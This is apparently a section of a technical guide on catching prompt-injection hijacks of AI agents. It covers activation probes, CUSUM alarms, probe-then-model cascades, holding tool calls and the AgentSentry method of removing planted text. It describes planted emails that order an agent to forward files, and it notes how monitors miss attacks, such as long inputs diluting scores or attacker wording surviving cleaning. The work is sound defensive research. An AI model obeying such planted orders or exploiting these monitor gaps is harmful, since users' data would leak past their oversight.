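These delays are averages, so a detector whose mean delay equals the deadline will often miss it. The detector in the first row, which needs about 20 readings on average, would meet a 20-reading deadline only a little more than half the time. The figures also assume independent scores. In Itkin's hallucination study, correlation between neighbouring scores made the delay roughly twice what theory predicted. Even if doubled, the first two delays would fit within 140 tokens.

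Detection delays fit less easily if the model writes no reasoning, because the call then starts right after the email and leaves only 60 tokens in which to raise the alarm. A delay of 28 readings still fits, a doubled delay of 56 barely does, and two full 50-token blocks do not.

The software can hold every consequential tool call until the detector has scored the call's last token and returned a result. A slow probe then makes the user wait, but the call can't run before the check finishes. Read-only calls may need holding too, since a request to open a web page can carry stolen data in the address. Holding calls doesn't help if the detector needs more readings than the session contains.

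### How often alarms come before a failure

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measured how often probes raise the alarm before a failure begins. They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, so their results don't measure hijack detection. Their method, called PREWARN, carries over to any failure with a known starting token, the onset:

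1. Choose a false-alarm budget, such as 5% of healthy responses, and set the threshold on validation data to stay within it.
2. Run the detector on new responses and record the first alarm in each.
3. Compare that alarm with the onset.

The detection rate is the share of failing responses with an alarm at any point. The early-warning rate is the share of those alarms that come before the onset, and the lead is the median distance between the alarm and the onset. Because the early-warning rate leaves out failures with no alarm, the table below shows it multiplied by the detection rate, which gives the share of all loops with an alarm before the onset. The probes are linear and use the model's own activations as input.

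| Model | False-alarm budget | Loops with any alarm | Loops with an alarm before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5% | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus-8B | 1% | 98% | 42% | 38 tokens after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 97% | 18% | 250 tokens after |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |
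| Mistral-7B | 1% | 89% | 7% | 300 tokens after |

All three probes had an AUROC above 0.99, so AUROC did not reveal these differences. A rule that flags only the last token of a response that hits the length limit also scored about 0.999, even though it can never give advance warning. When De Negri and colleagues compared 27 ways of training a probe, the ranking by AUROC only weakly predicted which probes would flag the tokens just before the onset. A builder should therefore choose between probes by how many alarms they raise before the deadline at the false-alarm rate the service will use.

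Hijack detection has an easier deadline because an alarm after adoption can still stop the call. But the tighter false-alarm budget delayed the alarms a great deal. If hijacks followed the Llama pattern at that budget, the median alarm would come 250 tokens after adoption, well past the 140 tokens in the timeline. An email service may also need a false-alarm rate far below 1%.

Detectors commonly suppress false alarms by requiring several flagged tokens in a row. De Negri and colleagues tried runs of 16 and 64 tokens, lowering the threshold each time to use the same 5% budget. The lower thresholds flagged many more tokens. On Mistral, with runs of 64, the flagged share of the 256 tokens before the onset rose from 3% to 41%. But the median first alarm came later, at 114 tokens after the onset instead of 108, because an alarm can come only when a run is complete, 63 tokens after it starts.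 Many of the additional flags belonged to runs that were still incomplete at the onset.

In the timeline without reasoning, the call is only 60 tokens long, so a 64-token rule could never catch an adoption that begins with it. CUSUM has no fixed waiting time, since a few very high scores can take it over the threshold. De Negri and colleagues didn't test CUSUM, so their result is evidence against requiring long runs of flags, not against accumulation in general.

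### Running probes inside live inference

Researchers usually collect activations from one text at a time. A live service runs many users' requests through the model together, so the detector has to keep each request's activations separate. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, two common ways of running language models. vLLM combines tokens from many requests in each pass and changes the mix at every step, so the library matches each activation to its request and token again at every step.

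Each probe can run inline or asynchronously. Generation waits for an inline probe, which can abort the request before the next token. On vLLM, though, at least one more token usually appears because the engine has already scheduled it. Making the engine wait also delays every request in the batch. An asynchronous probe reads from a queue while generation continues, so it adds no waiting but can't stop the request itself.

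For an agent, it is often better to run probes asynchronously and hold each tool call until the probe's verdict arrives. The model can write the whole call without causing harm, and Undercurrent normally finishes the queue when a request ends, before it returns the verdict. The builder has to write the code that holds the call, because the library's only intervention is to abort.

An inline probe can have a time limit, after which the request either continues (failing open) or stops (failing closed). A detector that guards payments or outgoing files should fail closed. When a probe can't keep up and its queue fills, the system can either discard readings or make the model wait. When Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe, discarding lost about half the readings, while waiting cut the model's speed by 53%. Waiting is safer for consequential calls because a hijack may produce only a few useful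 readings.

Inline probes added little processing time, but the test used a small system. Eight probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token to GPT-2 on a laptop processor, or about 2.7% of the time for one step. The effect on overall speed was within the noise. Khatri reports no measurements on graphics processors, where each step is much shorter and the same probes could take a larger share of it.

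The number of arithmetic operations a monitor needs doesn't depend on the hardware. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter monitor would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The Iris probe is similarly small compared with the model it monitors.

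### Cascades: a probe first, then a language model

In a cascade, a probe that takes little compute scores every input, and a slower, more accurate monitor checks the doubtful cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built one to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cascade accepts prompts that score below the lower of two thresholds, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model.

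With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second monitor, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the inference cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has used these findings in probes that now protect Gemini's users.

The probes often failed on long inputs. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because harmless tokens diluted the few that mattered. Another linear probe used the highest value of a moving average and missed under 2% of the attacks, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues struck a better balance with a more elaborate probe, which takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest.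 It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. An agent that reads long email threads or code files poses the same problem, so a builder should test the detector on inputs as long as the longest the agent will read.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade that Anthropic developed to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token while the model answers. A moving average smooths the scores, so one odd token rarely matters, and the detector stores only one number between tokens. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe's logit at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

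Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those alarms, leaving 0.05% of traffic flagged for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on every exchange. About a factor of three of that saving came from a newer, more efficient classifier.

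People also attacked the complete system for an estimated 1,736 hours, which is stronger evidence than a replay of old attacks. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports using a text monitor for the second check on a hijack alarm. The rates come from jailbreaks and may not hold for planted emails. If they did, and each session counted as one exchange, the service with 10,000 sessions a day would need about 550 second checks and would block about five sessions each day.

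### What to do when the alarm goes off

A procedure that disrupts the user's work less than stopping the session has five steps:

1. Hold the tool call, and any later ones.
2. Run the second check on the held call, the user's request and the suspect text.
3. If the check confirms the alarm, find the planted text.
4. Remove it, along with everything the model computed after reading it.
5. Let the model continue from that point, and monitor it again.

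CUSUM can help with the third step, because its last reset to zero estimates when the change began. Suppose a CUSUM on the email's tokens was last at zero at token 698 and passed the threshold at token 725. The estimated start of the suspect text is then about token 699, close to the true start at 701. As in the nine-score example, the estimate can be off by several readings, so the builder should remove whole sentences or paragraphs.

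To locate the planted order, the builder needs to run the CUSUM over the tool outputs, using a probe that detects exposure to such an order. A CUSUM over the model's reasoning would last have been at zero near token 840, which marks when the model adopted the order, not where the order appears. The end of the order is harder to find than its start, because later tokens attend to the order and their scores may stay high. After making a cut, the builder can rescore the email and remove more if the CUSUM still climbs. Nobody appears to have tested this way of locating planted text with activation scores.

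Besides deleting the sentence from the log, the system has to discard the held call and the reasoning the model has already written, and process the rest of the email again. Every activation after token 700 may carry information from the deleted sentence, and so may that reasoning. The system can keep the stored results for tokens 1 to 698.

### A worked case: AgentSentry

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete version of this procedure, in which the system finds the influence of planted text, removes it and lets the agent continue. The system reads the agent's proposed actions instead of its activations, so it also works with models whose activations the user can't access.

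After each tool output, and before the agent's next action, the system runs the agent four times without executing any calls. It varies two things. The instruction is either the user's request or a neutral prompt to summarise the new content and propose a next step, and the tool output is either the original or a cleaned version with commands removed. Each proposed action gets a severity of 2 if it would send data or change something, 1 if it only reads data or its text strays from the user's goal, and 0 otherwise. The email assistant might produce these results:

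| Instruction | Email | Proposed action | Severity |
|---|---|---|---:|
| User's request | Original | Forward the files | 2 |
| Neutral prompt | Original | Forward the files | 2 |
| Neutral prompt | Cleaned | No tool call | 0 |
| User's request | Cleaned | Write the summary | 0 |

The influence of the planted text is the difference between the two runs with the neutral prompt, here 2 − 0 = 2. The neutral prompt doesn't contain the user's request, so the request can't explain the forwarding. The system raises an alarm if this influence is large enough and the model also proposes an action with severity above zero in the run with the user's request and the original email. It can also raise an alarm if the text's influence grows over several steps while the user's influence shrinks.

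After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned email, and the system removes or replans calls that depended on the planted text. The repair uses the same cleaning as the diagnosis, so the test has already shown that the cleaning changes the agent's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max against three families of attack. No attack succeeded, whereas average success rates were 26% to 39% without a defence. The agents completed the user's task in 74.6% of attacked runs on average. With Task Shield, a defence that blocks actions the user's request doesn't justify, they completed it in 37% to 53% of those runs, depending on the model.

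Removing only the planted text can let the agent still do what the user asked. In one case, a user asked for the best-rated French and Chinese restaurants in Paris and their prices, and the restaurant reviews contained an order to recommend a hotel. Another detector deleted the entire tool outputs, including the ratings, so the agent couldn't finish the task. AgentSentry kept the ratings, and the agent answered correctly without mentioning the hotel.

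The reported false-positive rate of zero is much weaker evidence. Every defence compared has the same rate, including one that cut Qwen3-Max's success on harmless tasks from 86% to 6%, so the rate evidently does not capture most of the disruption. Success on harmless tasks is more informative, and with AgentSentry it was unchanged on GPT-4o, five points higher on GPT-3.5-turbo and two points lower on Qwen3-Max.

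Accumulating evidence across steps contributed little. In a test on 560 office tasks, removing the component that tracks trends raised attack success from 0% to 1.1%, while removing the comparison with cleaned text raised it to 22.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that AgentDojo's planted instructions usually take effect immediately or within the next turn, which leaves little history to use.

AgentSentry needs up to four extra runs of the agent after every tool output. If it ran only when a probe raised an alarm, and the probe did so after 5% of tool outputs, the average would fall to at most 0.2 extra runs per output, but the combined system would miss every hijack that the probe missed. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The attacks used to test AgentSentry weren't designed to defeat it, and an attacker might find wording that survives the cleaning. Cleaning could also remove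 instructions that the user wants followed, such as the steps in a document.

Some alarms should go to a person instead:

- The second check is inconclusive and the held call could do serious harm.
- The user's task depends on instructions in the suspect text.
- The estimated change-point comes before a call that the software has already run. Resuming would leave the effects of that call in place, and someone may have to undo them.

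The user needs a short, specific question that most people could answer, such as "The supplier's email contains an instruction to send three contract files to this address. Do you want to send them?"

### When to reset the total, and when to replace the probe

The CUSUM total returns to zero when a new session starts or an alarm is cleared. If the system instead removes planted text and resumes, it should restore the total from just before that text, because the later scores came from a stream that no longer exists. A recurrent probe's memory should be reset or restored in the same way. Tool outputs should not be able to trigger a reset, because an attacker could then use them to clear the total.

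A reset can also happen by accident. Undercurrent creates a fresh probe for every request so that no user's data leaks into another's stream. But an agent often sends a new request for each turn, which would restart the total. The builder therefore has to store the total for the session and carry it from one request to the next. Each new request also contains the earlier conversation, so the detector should score only the new tokens. Otherwise it may count the same evidence again.

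A new version of the model needs a new probe. A linear probe's weights apply to particular directions in the old model's activations, and training can change what those directions represent. The best layer to probe may also change. The operator also has to set the baseline, slack and threshold again. Khatri warns that new prompt templates can degrade a probe too, so the operator should at least retest it when the developer's instructions change.

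To save work, the builder can run the text of recorded sessions through the new model to get new activations. The exposure labels remain valid because the planted text is in the same place. The new model may not follow instructions that the old one followed, so the builder has to run the attacks again to label adoption. Until the new detector passes its tests, a text monitor can check the consequential calls.

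Changing the serving software can break a detector even when the model stays the same. In some models on vLLM, a layer returns its latest update and the residual stream separately, and a simple recording tool would record only the update. The probe would then produce plausible numbers from the wrong vector. Khatri tests for this by running the same prompt through both serving systems and requiring the activations to agree within one part in a thousand. A builder can run the same test before every release.
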